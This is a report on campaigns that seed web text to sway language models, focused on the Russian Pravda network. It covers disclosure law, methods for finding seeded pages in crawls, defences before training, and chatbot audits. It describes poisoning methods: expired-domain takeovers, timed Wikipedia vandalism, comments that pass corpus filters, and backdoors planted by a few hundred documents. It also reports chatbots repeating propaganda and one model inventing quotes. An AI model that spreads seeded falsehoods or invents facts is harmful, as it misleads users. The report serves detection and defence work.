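The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers messages by or for political actors and messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. The rules can apply to a post if its creator was paid, but they don't cover unpaid personal opinions. Each ad needs a label that identifies the sponsor and the vote or law concerned, and a longer notice that states the sums involved and their source. Sponsors from outside the EU generally can't buy such advertising in the three months before an election.

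The definition of political advertising includes in-house work and publication by any means, so it could cover an article that a campaign publishes on its own site for chatbots to repeat before an election. This reading is untested, and a publisher could argue that the article is ordinary editorial content.

The regulation also provides for a European repository of online political advertisements. In the meantime, the existing libraries have become less useful, because Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU when the rules took effect. Sponsors who can't buy advertisements from them may turn to creators and websites, which are harder to search.

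Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must show on whose behalf an advertisement appears and who paid for it. Very large platforms must also keep each advertisement in a searchable repository while it runs and for one year afterwards. A platform may keep incomplete records. The Commission's fine on X included €35 million for a repository that lacked, among other things, the name of the payer. The Act's advertising rules don't apply to an article on a sponsor's own website.

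EU sanctions help AI developers exclude a few known publishers. The EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik in March 2022 and has since added other Russian outlets to the ban. Anyone can look up the names in the EU's Official Journal, and developers can block the outlets' domains, as TildeOpen's developers did. But someone still has to connect each new domain with a listed outlet.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required organisations to disclose that AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The disclosure doesn't identify the text's sponsor.

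### What developers must publish about training data

All of these rules concern the people who publish or pay for content. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

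The Commission's template covers the main public datasets, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and scraped websites. For scraped data, developers must name their crawlers, give the collection period and describe the kinds of sites they visited. They must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

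The top ten percent of domains may include smaller sites than one would expect. A monthly Common Crawl release holds an average of about 50 pages from each of roughly 40 million domains, and most domains have fewer. If a developer's own crawl were similar, the German Pravda site, with more than 800,000 articles, would almost certainly make the list. The Clock Tower X sites are less certain to appear, because Drop Site describes only hundreds of posts across the whole network. A single site may have only a few dozen, so its inclusion would depend on how much of it the crawler collected.

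However, the domain list covers only what the developer scraped or had others scrape for it. If the pages came from Common Crawl or another public dataset, the summary can just name that dataset, and a monitor would then have to search it. The template also doesn't ask for individual pages, so the list would show only Reddit's domain for a comment planted on Reddit.

An outsider could therefore find a large seeded site in a published summary, but should not expect to find a small one. A match would show that the developer had scraped the domain, but not which articles it trained the model on or how often. A missing domain would prove very little. The summary also leaves out retrieval, the route that Stouffer described for the Clock Tower X sites.

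California's training data law, in force since January 2026, is less useful for this purpose because it requires developers to provide a high-level description of their datasets but not a list of domains.

### What each record can contribute

| Record | What it reveals | How late it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARA contracts | Client, promised work and price | About ten days for a new client; Clock Tower X's June filing included payments for April | Unregistered agents, domestic sponsors and work done entirely abroad |
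| FARA informational materials | The published text and its label | Within 48 hours if the agent complies | Unfiled material and copies on other sites |
| FARA accounts | Money received and subcontractors | Six months or more; Clock Tower X filed a statement in May, eight months after registering | What each payment bought, and sometimes who received it |
| FTC endorsement labels | That someone paid the creator, and often who | When the post appears | Unlabelled posts and most political messages |
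| US campaign finance reports | Payments by campaigns and political committees | Usually weeks to months | Creators hired through agencies, and many nonprofits' donors |
| EU political advertising notices | Sponsor, cost and related vote or law | When the advertisement appears | Publishers who don't treat their content as advertising |
| Digital Services Act repositories | Advertisement, payer, dates and reach | While the advertisement runs | Undeclared deals and sponsors' own websites |
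| EU sanctions lists | Names of banned outlets | Often years after an outlet starts publishing | New domains and unattributed networks |
| AI Act training summaries | Datasets and the largest scraped domains | When the model enters the EU market, or by August 2027 for older models | Small sites, individual pages and retrieval |

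## Searching crawls and training corpora for seeded text

If a developer's published summary lists only Common Crawl, a monitor can search the crawl itself. The monitor starts with a list of suspect domains and ends by counting the pages that would pass a developer's filters. The early steps require few resources because they need only the crawl's index.

### From a list of domains to a count of pages

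The monitor first lists the campaign's domains, including subdomains and former addresses. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, show how to do this on a large scale. They took state and public media outlets from the State Media Monitor database, had a language model suggest each outlet's web addresses, and checked every address by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. The check matters because one wrong domain adds an unrelated publisher's whole output to the count.

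The next step is to query the index. Common Crawl publishes one for each release, with a row for every capture that gives the page's address, the time, a fingerprint of the content and the place where the archive stores the page. DFRLab used Athena, an Amazon service that runs database queries on such files. A query for one domain in one release looks like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS captures,
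       COUNT(DISTINCT url) AS pages,
       COUNT(DISTINCT content_digest) AS versions
FROM ccindex
WHERE crawl = 'CC-MAIN-2025-51'
  AND subset = 'warc'
  AND url_host_registered_domain = 'SUSPECT DOMAIN'
```

It makes sense to repeat the query on every release to track a domain's history. The number of archived articles from the English-language Pravda site, for example, rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably started to assign the domain a higher value. Someone who checked only once, in the autumn of 2024, would have dismissed the site.

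The monitor then compares the captures with the site's sitemap. DFRLab found that the number of pages in the Pravda sitemap was growing much faster than the number in the archive, so Common Crawl collected far fewer pages than the site published. The monitor should save dated copies of the sitemap, because the operator can edit it. A captured page that is missing from the current sitemap may be an article the operator has deleted.

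The monitor also has to open some of the stored pages to see whether they contain text. On the Glassbridge domains, the news pages were empty shells but the press releases were complete, so the monitor should sample each type of page separately. A small sample can miss pages that contain text. If ten randomly chosen pages are all empty, up to 26% of the pages could still contain text (at 95% confidence). If a hundred are all empty, the limit falls to 3%.

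Finding only empty page shells in Common Crawl doesn't rule out that other crawls captured the articles' text. Graf and colleagues describe crawlers that open each page in a browser and run its scripts, and such a crawler would probably have collected the Glassbridge articles.

Next, the monitor extracts the text and runs an open corpus's own filters on it. Dolma 3's filters first check the page's address against blocklists and apply rules on length, symbols and repetition. A language classifier must then give the page a more than 65% probability of being in English. Finally, a quality classifier scores the page against a threshold that varies by topic. False claims can pass all these filters. In one simulation by Graf and colleagues, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed them all.

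The pass rates that Graf and colleagues measured give a rough idea of what might happen to the 40,000 Pravda pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| In the archive | | 40,000 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 11,520 |
| English filters | 40.4% | 4,650 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 2,190 |

The result is about 2,200 pages, or 5.5%. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from ordinary pages with comments, in many languages. Nearly all pages on an English-language site should pass the English filters, and without those filters about 5,400 would survive. If the domain is on a blocklist, none would. The Pravda site also copies much of its material, so deduplication might reduce the count, although it made no difference in the comment test. Other developers use different filters and thresholds.

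The last step is to count the surviving texts by claim. If the 2,200 Pravda pages averaged 500 tokens, they would contain 1.1 million tokens, more than the half a million that shifted a preference in small models. But those half a million tokens all promoted one company, while the Pravda pages cover thousands of news stories.

An article that stays online can enter training several times, because crawlers capture it repeatedly and deduplication may not remove every copy. FineWeb, a large open corpus made from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each release but not between releases. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in it, but only 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole corpus. According to DFRLab, Common Crawl archived one RT article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times in 2023.

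### Searching open corpora

If a corpus is open, the monitor can search it for the pages instead of estimating how many were kept. FineWeb records each page's address, so Li and colleagues could match their list of domains against it. The English version they used runs to mid-2025 and could contain some of the Pravda captures. The version they used for other languages stops in mid-2024, before Common Crawl began collecting the English-language site heavily, so it is of little use for studying the network's recent output.

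A search by address misses copies on other websites. To find those, the monitor needs a phrase index, such as the one *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. Even with 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes only about 42 halvings. The number of entries that begin with the phrase is the number of times it occurs.

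*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that can be as small as 26% of the text's size. Its developers built it to find test questions that have leaked into training data, and they plan to keep indexing new Common Crawl releases. The same search would work for seeded phrases.

Phrase counts can also show what a corpus most often links to a subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula. For a word *w* after a context *c*,

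P(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c),

where *c* is the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus. Suppose "the best eye clinic in Leeds is" occurs 40 times, and the same clinic's name follows in 34 of them. The result is 0.85, and a monitor can read the 34 documents. If most of them are comments on unrelated sites, that would be a good reason to investigate.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, which takes a chatbot's answer and searches for its wording in the full training data of the open OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows up to ten documents for each. A search takes 4.5 seconds on average.

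OLMoTrace measures how distinctive a stretch of text is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens; a lower product means the text is more distinctive. Five common words that each make up 1% of the corpus give 10⁻¹⁰, while two rare names that each make up one ten-millionth give 10⁻¹⁴. The names are therefore the better search phrase, although they are shorter. A monitor can choose search phrases in the same way.

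A match shows that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of a model's answer, and many of the matches are only loosely related to it. A language model used to rate relevance from 0 to 3 gave the top document an average score of 1.82.

Exact search also works poorly on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed variables in code. On excerpts of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source first, because every new name broke a match. On seven-token excerpts, OLMoTrace did better than the other method. The test used code, but a rewritten article poses a similar problem. A monitor should search for short details that a rewriter is likely to keep, such as an invented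 name or a wrong figure. It can then use an embedding search to look for other versions.

### Closed corpora

Outsiders can't search a closed developer's corpus. They can show that a text was in Common Crawl, but not whether a particular developer kept it or removed it with a blacklist, or how often the model was trained on it. In 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation, yet DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the site's articles. A page missing from Common Crawl may still be in a closed corpus, because the developer may have used its own crawler.

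The developer itself could run such a search. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work for any model if the company offering it has the full training data. A monitor could send the company a list of domains and phrases and ask only for counts, which would reveal little else about the corpus. The monitor would have to trust the answer, but could partly check it by including phrases from a public dataset that the company says it used. A count of zero for those phrases would suggest that the search was faulty or that the company's filters had removed the pages.

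### Wikipedia snapshots and expired domains

Much of the concern about outsiders planting text in web-scale datasets goes back to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines one weakness in datasets that consist only of web addresses and another in Wikipedia snapshots.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images later. If a domain on the list has expired, its new owner can put different images at the same addresses. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images.

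Wikipedia offers downloadable snapshots of its content. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. When Carlini and colleagues studied this, Wikipedia made its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a predictable order. From past edits alone, they estimated that an attacker could have put false text into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expected blocks and limits on editing to keep the rates lower in practice.

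Researchers have looked for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains in image datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. In one dataset they found a single match, where a domain speculator was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found no evidence of an attack, although millions of domains had at least one changed image. Someone monitoring for seeded text can use the same test by looking for domains that have a new owner and whose archived pages suddenly change subject.

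Both weaknesses have since shrunk. Six of the ten datasets in the study now publish a fingerprint of each image, so users can reject files that have changed. This check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a site's later owner can't alter an old capture, but future releases may include the new owner's pages.

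Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, now provides snapshots monthly instead of twice a month and is replacing the old format with new export files, so the 6.5% estimate describes a process that has since changed. But a monthly schedule doesn't give editors more time to catch a false edit made just before a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

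A developer can do something similar without Wikimedia's help. Wikimedia's export files include the revision history of pages, so a developer can wait a few days after a snapshot and then drop any passage that editors have since removed.

This doesn't work for the rest of the web, because most websites have no public edit history and no independent editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a claim only if it appears on many different websites. But a network like Pravda runs many sites, so a developer would have to count independent publishers instead.

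### Defences before training

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers handle comments separately from the rest of a page. Current filters mostly evaluate a page as a whole, so a planted comment can enter the corpus if it appears under a good article. An extractor that recognizes comments would either remove them or filter them separately. WordPress powers 85% of the pages with comments, so rules for WordPress would cover most of them. Removing every comment would also delete useful discussion, and it would not remove text planted on websites that the campaign owns.

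Provenance-based weighting is a less drastic option, in which the developer trains less often on pages from riskier sources, such as pages where anyone can post without an account. According to Graf and colleagues' figures, such pages make up only about 0.8% of the crawl. A developer could also give less weight to new domains with no named publisher, but that would reduce the influence of legitimate new websites too.

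The third suggestion is to compare captures of the same page from different crawls and look more closely at comments added since the earlier capture. If a gardening article from 2015 gains a comment about an eye clinic, the filter can check that comment without judging the article again. This works only if an earlier crawl captured the page. Honest discussions also grow over time, so the filter shouldn't delete a comment just because it is new.

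Website owners can reduce the number of pages where a campaign can post by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and looking for repetitive comments.

### Choosing what to do after a hit

A developer that finds suspicious text must choose whether to remove it, give it less weight, label its source or hold it back for review.

| Action | Cost | Main error | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
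| Remove | Low | Deletes honest text along with seeded text | Domains that belong to a known campaign; repeated trigger strings |
| Downweight | Low | Lets some seeded text through | Suspicious sources without clear proof |
| Label | Moderate, because someone must keep the labels up to date | The model may ignore the label | Openly state-run or sponsored sources with useful content |
| Hold back for review | High | Delays honest text | Small languages and websites with mixed content |

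Removing seeded text works best with a reliable list of domains, because a text classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of pages would delete about 2 million legitimate pages from every Common Crawl release. But a domain list misses copies on other sites, so the developer should also search for the campaign's distinctive phrases.

Downweighting suspicious pages doesn't reduce their effect in proportion. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, about 520,000 seeded tokens shifted a base model's preference by 11.2 points, while 60,000 tokens shifted a smaller model's by 4.7 points. Training on only a tenth of the suspicious pages might therefore still leave 40% of the effect, though the comparison is rough because the models differ in size. Downweighting is also a poor defence against backdoors. If a corpus contains 2,500 seeded documents with the same trigger, keeping a tenth of them leaves 250,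 which was enough to install a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Labelling keeps the text but records its source, for the model or for other developers who use the corpus. It is unclear how well this protects a model against seeded claims. Labels also go out of date. In 2025, State Media Monitor changed its rating of the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to state-controlled. A developer that removes all state-controlled outlets could therefore delete Radio Free Asia's reporting on China along with China's own state media.

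Review can prevent such mistakes, but it is slow. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 73 hours for 2,200 pages and more than 1,300 hours for 40,000. Reviewers can save time by judging groups of near-duplicates together.

### Small languages and data voids

Mistaken removals do the most damage in languages with little text online. The table uses Li and colleagues' figures for FineWeb's non-English pages to show how much a broad domain list could remove. It doesn't measure covert seeding, because most state media publish openly.

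| Language | State media's share of all pages | State-controlled outlets' share of those | Loss if a developer removes state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |

By contrast, all state media together make up only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages. Seeding is also most dangerous in small languages, because a campaign needs fewer pages to dominate a subject. Developers may then train on the remaining text more than once. *TildeOpen LLM* reports using its Latvian data about 2.35 times on average, so a seeded Latvian page would probably have been used more than twice.

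After blacklisting domains, TildeOpen's developers sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. They argue that Russian law punishes dissent on some of these subjects, so the surviving web text is one-sided. But a topic filter also removes exiled journalists' reports on the war and ordinary people's arguments about it. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They have not tested the model for political bias, so we don't know whether the filter helped.

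Removing state-controlled outlets can also leave a data void. In English-language crawls, the share of state media pages that came from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers opting out of crawling, since the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. If a developer now removes the state-controlled outlets too, very little state or public media is left.

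DFRLab notes that few non-Russian sources covered the subject of RT's article on biological laboratories. Removing the article would take a false claim out of the corpus without adding a correct account, so the next website to repeat the claim might supply most of what a model learns about the subject. Before removing a source, a developer should therefore check what else the corpus contains on the subject. If there is almost nothing, it should license or collect reliable reporting when it removes the source.

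## Testing whether models have absorbed seeded text

If a developer trains on seeded pages before anyone finds them, an outsider can still test whether the finished model absorbed the text. Researchers mostly either give a base model the start of a known article to see whether it continues in the original words, or ask a chatbot about a false claim, ideally with web access on and then off. The most common mistake in interpreting the results is assuming that a chatbot learned a claim in training when it had just found it on the web.

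### Completing a known article

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a researcher can paste in an article's first sentence and compare the output with the rest of the article. Chat models tend to answer instead, so DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base.

Common Crawl had archived RT's article about biological laboratories at least 17 times, and Llama reproduced it almost verbatim. Llama reproduced a press release from the state broadcaster China Global Television Network about its Iraq War documentary nearly as closely. But it reproduced nothing from RRN, the Doppelgänger site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

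Repetition may explain this result, because models memorize exact wording mainly when they see the same text many times. The number of copies of each article therefore matters more than the size of the site. Seventeen captures of one article, plus any copies elsewhere, may leave a stronger trace than 10,000 pages captured once or twice each. Meta's filters may also have removed RRN, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

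A model's failure to recite an article doesn't prove that the article was absent from its training data. A model can also pick up a claim from many differently worded articles without memorizing any of them. Llama's failure to complete a Pravda article published after December 2023 would mean nothing, because its training data ends that month.

Successful recitation is much better evidence, but it doesn't identify the source. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers found passages that a model could complete, removed them from its training data and trained it again. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages when they removed only exact matches, but about 1% when they also removed approximate matches. Llama's recitation therefore shows that it very probably trained on RT's article or close copies of it, but the copies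 could have come from other websites.

A model may also guess a predictable phrase it has never seen. To check for this, a researcher can run the same test on articles the same outlet published after the model's training data ends. If the model's continuations match those articles just as closely, it is only imitating the outlet's style.

Partial matches need a score. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a method that needs only the model's output, so it can also work on commercial chatbots. The researcher gives the model the first *k* words of a text, asks it to reconstruct the rest, and collects *d* different attempts. Each attempt oᵢ gets a score

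Sᵢ = sim(oᵢ, x₍>k₎),

which measures how similar it is to the real continuation. If the scores for a campaign's articles are clearly higher than those for articles the model can't have seen, the model probably trained on the campaign's text.

### Phrases from Chinese state media

The best evidence that state media has entered commercial models comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. The researchers collected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and 993 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave commercial models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

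They also searched CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, and found that 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long sequences of words with the state articles. The share reached almost 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a domain blocklist would have missed most of them.

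Messing, a co-author, later repeated the phrase test on newer models and found much higher completion rates. Larger models tend to memorize more of everything, so the increase doesn't show that developers now train on more state media.

Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, additional pretraining on scripted news. After 6,400 articles and standard instruction training in English, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about China's government. Training on unscripted state news or random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less strongly, so part of the effect came from Chinese text in general. The articles came at the end of pretraining, which probably made them more influential than the same number of pages scattered through a web corpus.

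Commercial models show a pattern that fits this. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to favour a government more when answering in its country's language if that country had little press freedom. These comparisons are weaker evidence about training, because languages differ in other ways too.

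The study shows that coordinated text can enter models and shift their answers. The researchers think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, so the study isn't evidence of a covert campaign aimed at AI.

### Asking a chatbot with web access on and off

To find out whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or looked it up, a researcher can ask the same question with web search on and off. The researcher should turn search off in the settings, or use the developer's programming interface without it, because telling the chatbot not to search isn't enough.

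| Web access off | Web access on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | Repeats the claim | The model learned it in training, or accepts whatever the question suggests |
| Repeats the claim | Corrects it | Same as above, but retrieval found better information |
| Doesn't repeat it | Repeats the claim | Retrieval |
| Doesn't repeat it | Doesn't repeat it | No sign of influence from either route |

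The first two rows are ambiguous because chatbots often go along with a false premise. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six repeated the claim as fact. A model that had never seen the claim might have invented a reason. But one chatbot cited three Pravda articles, which points to retrieval.

Models that anyone can download are easy to test because they can be run offline. Euronews (2026) reports that one such model, Mistral Small 3.2, backed a pro-Kremlin claim about the Ukrainian president's supposed cryptomining business and cited an investigation by R-FBI, a Russian organisation. If the model still cited the investigation when asked the same question offline, that would suggest it had learned the claim in training. Testers should also ask about invented claims to see whether the model backs those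 too.

Most chatbot audits have tested the products as the public uses them, usually with web access. These audits can show that people receive false answers, but most can't show that seeded text has entered a model's weights.

### Why two audits disagreed about the Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that four chatbots did so 5% of the time and found little evidence of LLM grooming.

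| | NewsGuard | *Misinformation Review* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in 3 wordings | 13 prompts, each run 4 times per chatbot from 2 countries |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

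The audits differ far less on how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network than on how often they repeated its claims. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the chatbots handled the claims and how the researchers scored the responses, not from how often the chatbots found the network.

Part of the gap comes from how NewsGuard worded its prompts. It tested each claim with an innocent question, a leading question and a "malign" prompt written to produce misinformation. Wording also made a large difference in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026), which tested four chatbots on seven false or manipulative narratives and collected 504 answers. Direct propaganda appeared in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions, 4.2% of answers to leading questions and 53.3% of answers to malign prompts. An audit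 that reported only the average, about 22%, would overstate how often people who ask neutral questions see propaganda.

If malign prompts had also succeeded 53.3% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the rate for the other two wordings would have been

(3 × 33.6 − 53.3) / 2 ≈ 24%.

This comparison is rough because the two audits used different models and claims, but it suggests that malign prompts alone don't explain the gap. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that innocent and leading prompts had also produced misinformation.

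Differences in scoring probably explain some of the rest. If a chatbot repeated a claim but urged caution, NewsGuard counted the answer as misinformation, whereas the *Misinformation Review* study counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the other study left out, and didn't publish separate results for each chatbot. Timing may matter too. The later study ran its prompts on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, and companies may have blocked some Pravda sites in the meantime.

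The later study is limited too, because its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts. Repeated runs of the same prompt differed by just 3–4% on average for three of the four chatbots, so the repeats added little new information. Using a few different prompts could have changed the 5% figure considerably. Results also varied by chatbot, with Gemini confirming false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

### Data voids or grooming

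The *Misinformation Review* study attributes the Pravda links to data voids. Its prompts included three about widely debunked claims, five adapted from NewsGuard and five about obscure details that matched Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to a Pravda site. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14 links in 160 answers, and those about obscure details produced 20 in 160. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of prompts.

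This is good evidence that chatbots retrieve Pravda articles when they find little else. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because seeded text should also have its greatest effect on subjects that few other pages cover. The study acknowledges that someone can create a data void deliberately. Even if a chatbot picks a Pravda article because reliable pages are lacking, the article may exist because of a campaign.

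The study also provides little evidence about training, since the chatbots could search the web. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about a third treated the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

Models can also produce false answers that come from neither seeding nor retrieval. In the Armenian audit, 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions concerned a story, spread through fake videos, that international celebrities had criticised the prime minister. Gemini added the names of a musician and an actress, but Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no such statements by either, so the model had apparently made up those details.

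### Newer audits of retrieval

In GDI's October 2026 audit, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their 128 answers. Many of these answers attributed the claim to a source or questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. The 20% and 34% figures are more comparable with the 5% in the *Misinformation Review* than the 70% is, though GDI chose questions on which chatbots were likely to fail.

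One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported this on 19 July, and the chatbots answered in August, so they almost certainly found the claim on the web. Mistral answered differently in each of eight runs. In some it found no evidence for the claim, while in others it stated the claim as fact, so an audit with a single run could have produced either result.

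NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which produced the Latvian election study, changed its interpretation as more data came in. In September 2026 its director, Jānis Sārts, said that someone had most likely poisoned language models deliberately before the vote, according to bb.lv, a Latvian news site. The centre had asked more than 50 questions and found that Russian propaganda influenced about 40% of the answers in Russian. A test in another country had not produced similar results.

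Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' full study of 18,263 answers, published in November, pointed to the assistants' retrieval practices instead. Hostile-state sources appeared in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers, with no rise before the election. In a parallel test on Sweden's election, 20.9% of Russian answers cited such sources, while Defence24 reports that no other language exceeded 0.6%. A campaign aimed only at Latvia wouldn't explain the Swedish result. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence, because a campaign could have published its pages long before the vote.

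The rates also varied between assistants, from 16.8% of Russian answers about Latvia for OpenAI Search to 57.5% for Gemini. Since all the assistants were asked about the same election and had the same web to draw on, much of this difference must come from how each company selects sources. The rates also depended on the question's wording. When researchers asked about discrimination against Russian speakers, 80% of answers cited a hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% when they asked a neutral question about minority-language rights.

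Data voids don't explain these results well, because the assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics. Readers also got little warning, since only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the main text.

Counting links can also miss sources. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from.

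### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

The American Sunlight Project has tried to calculate how many answers influenced by Russia reach chatbot users in the EU. It estimates at least 504,060 a month about Ukraine. For each country, the calculation is

answers = population × share using chatbots for news × Ukraine's share of searches × prompts per visit × 0.18.

The share using chatbots comes from the 2025 Reuters Digital News Report, and Ukraine's share of searches comes from Google Trends. The number of prompts per visit comes from a study of chatbot use in general. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the war in five languages and found that 18% of answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month.

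The Project calls its figure a conservative baseline, partly because it assumes that each person who uses chatbots for news does so only once a month. If each did so four times a month, the total would be about two million.

But the estimate could also be too high. ISD wrote its own questions, and those biased in favour of Russia were more likely to produce Russian sources. If the rate for ordinary users' questions were 9%, the total would fall to about 250,000. Google Trends is another source of uncertainty because it shows how popular a topic is relative to the others in a comparison, so Ukraine's calculated share depends on which other topics the Project included.

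The word "influenced" can also mislead, because an answer can cite a Russian source to correct it. The estimate gives a useful order of magnitude for how often people may receive answers that cite Russian state sources. It doesn't measure how many users believed a false claim or what models absorbed in training.

### Separating training from retrieval

| Evidence | Mainly concerns | Reason |
|---|---|---|
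| DFRLab's article completions | Training | The base model worked from its weights |
| Waight and colleagues' phrase completions | Training | Long, distinctive phrases are hard to guess |
| Waight and colleagues' language comparisons | Training, indirectly | Other differences between languages could contribute |
| NewsGuard and the *Misinformation Review* study | Retrieval, with training possible | Most of the chatbots could cite current web pages |
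| Hovhannisyan and colleagues' Armenian audit | Unclear | A false answer may come from training, retrieval or invention |
| GDI's data void audit | Retrieval | The chatbots searched for the claims, some of them only weeks old |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' election study and ISD's audit | Retrieval | They measured citations |
| The American Sunlight Project's estimate | Retrieval | It relies on ISD's citation rate |

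A better test would use the same version of a model throughout. The researcher would choose false claims that a campaign published well before the model's training cutoff and that still appear in Common Crawl, and pair each one with an equally plausible claim that nobody has published, such as the same story about a different village. The researcher would then ask neutral questions about both claims several times under three conditions: with web access off, with it on, and with it on but the campaign's domains blocked.

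Suppose there are 200 pairs, and the model repeats these numbers of claims:

| | Published claims | Unpublished partners |
|---|---|---|
| Web access off | 24 | 10 |
| Web access on | 70 | 10 |
| Web access on, campaign's domains blocked | 60 | 10 |

With web access off, the model repeats 12% of the published claims and 5% of their partners. This seven-point difference is the evidence that the model learned the claims in training, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the answers were independent. Web access adds 23 points, but blocking the campaign's domains removes only five of them, so most of the retrieval effect comes from other sites carrying the same claims.

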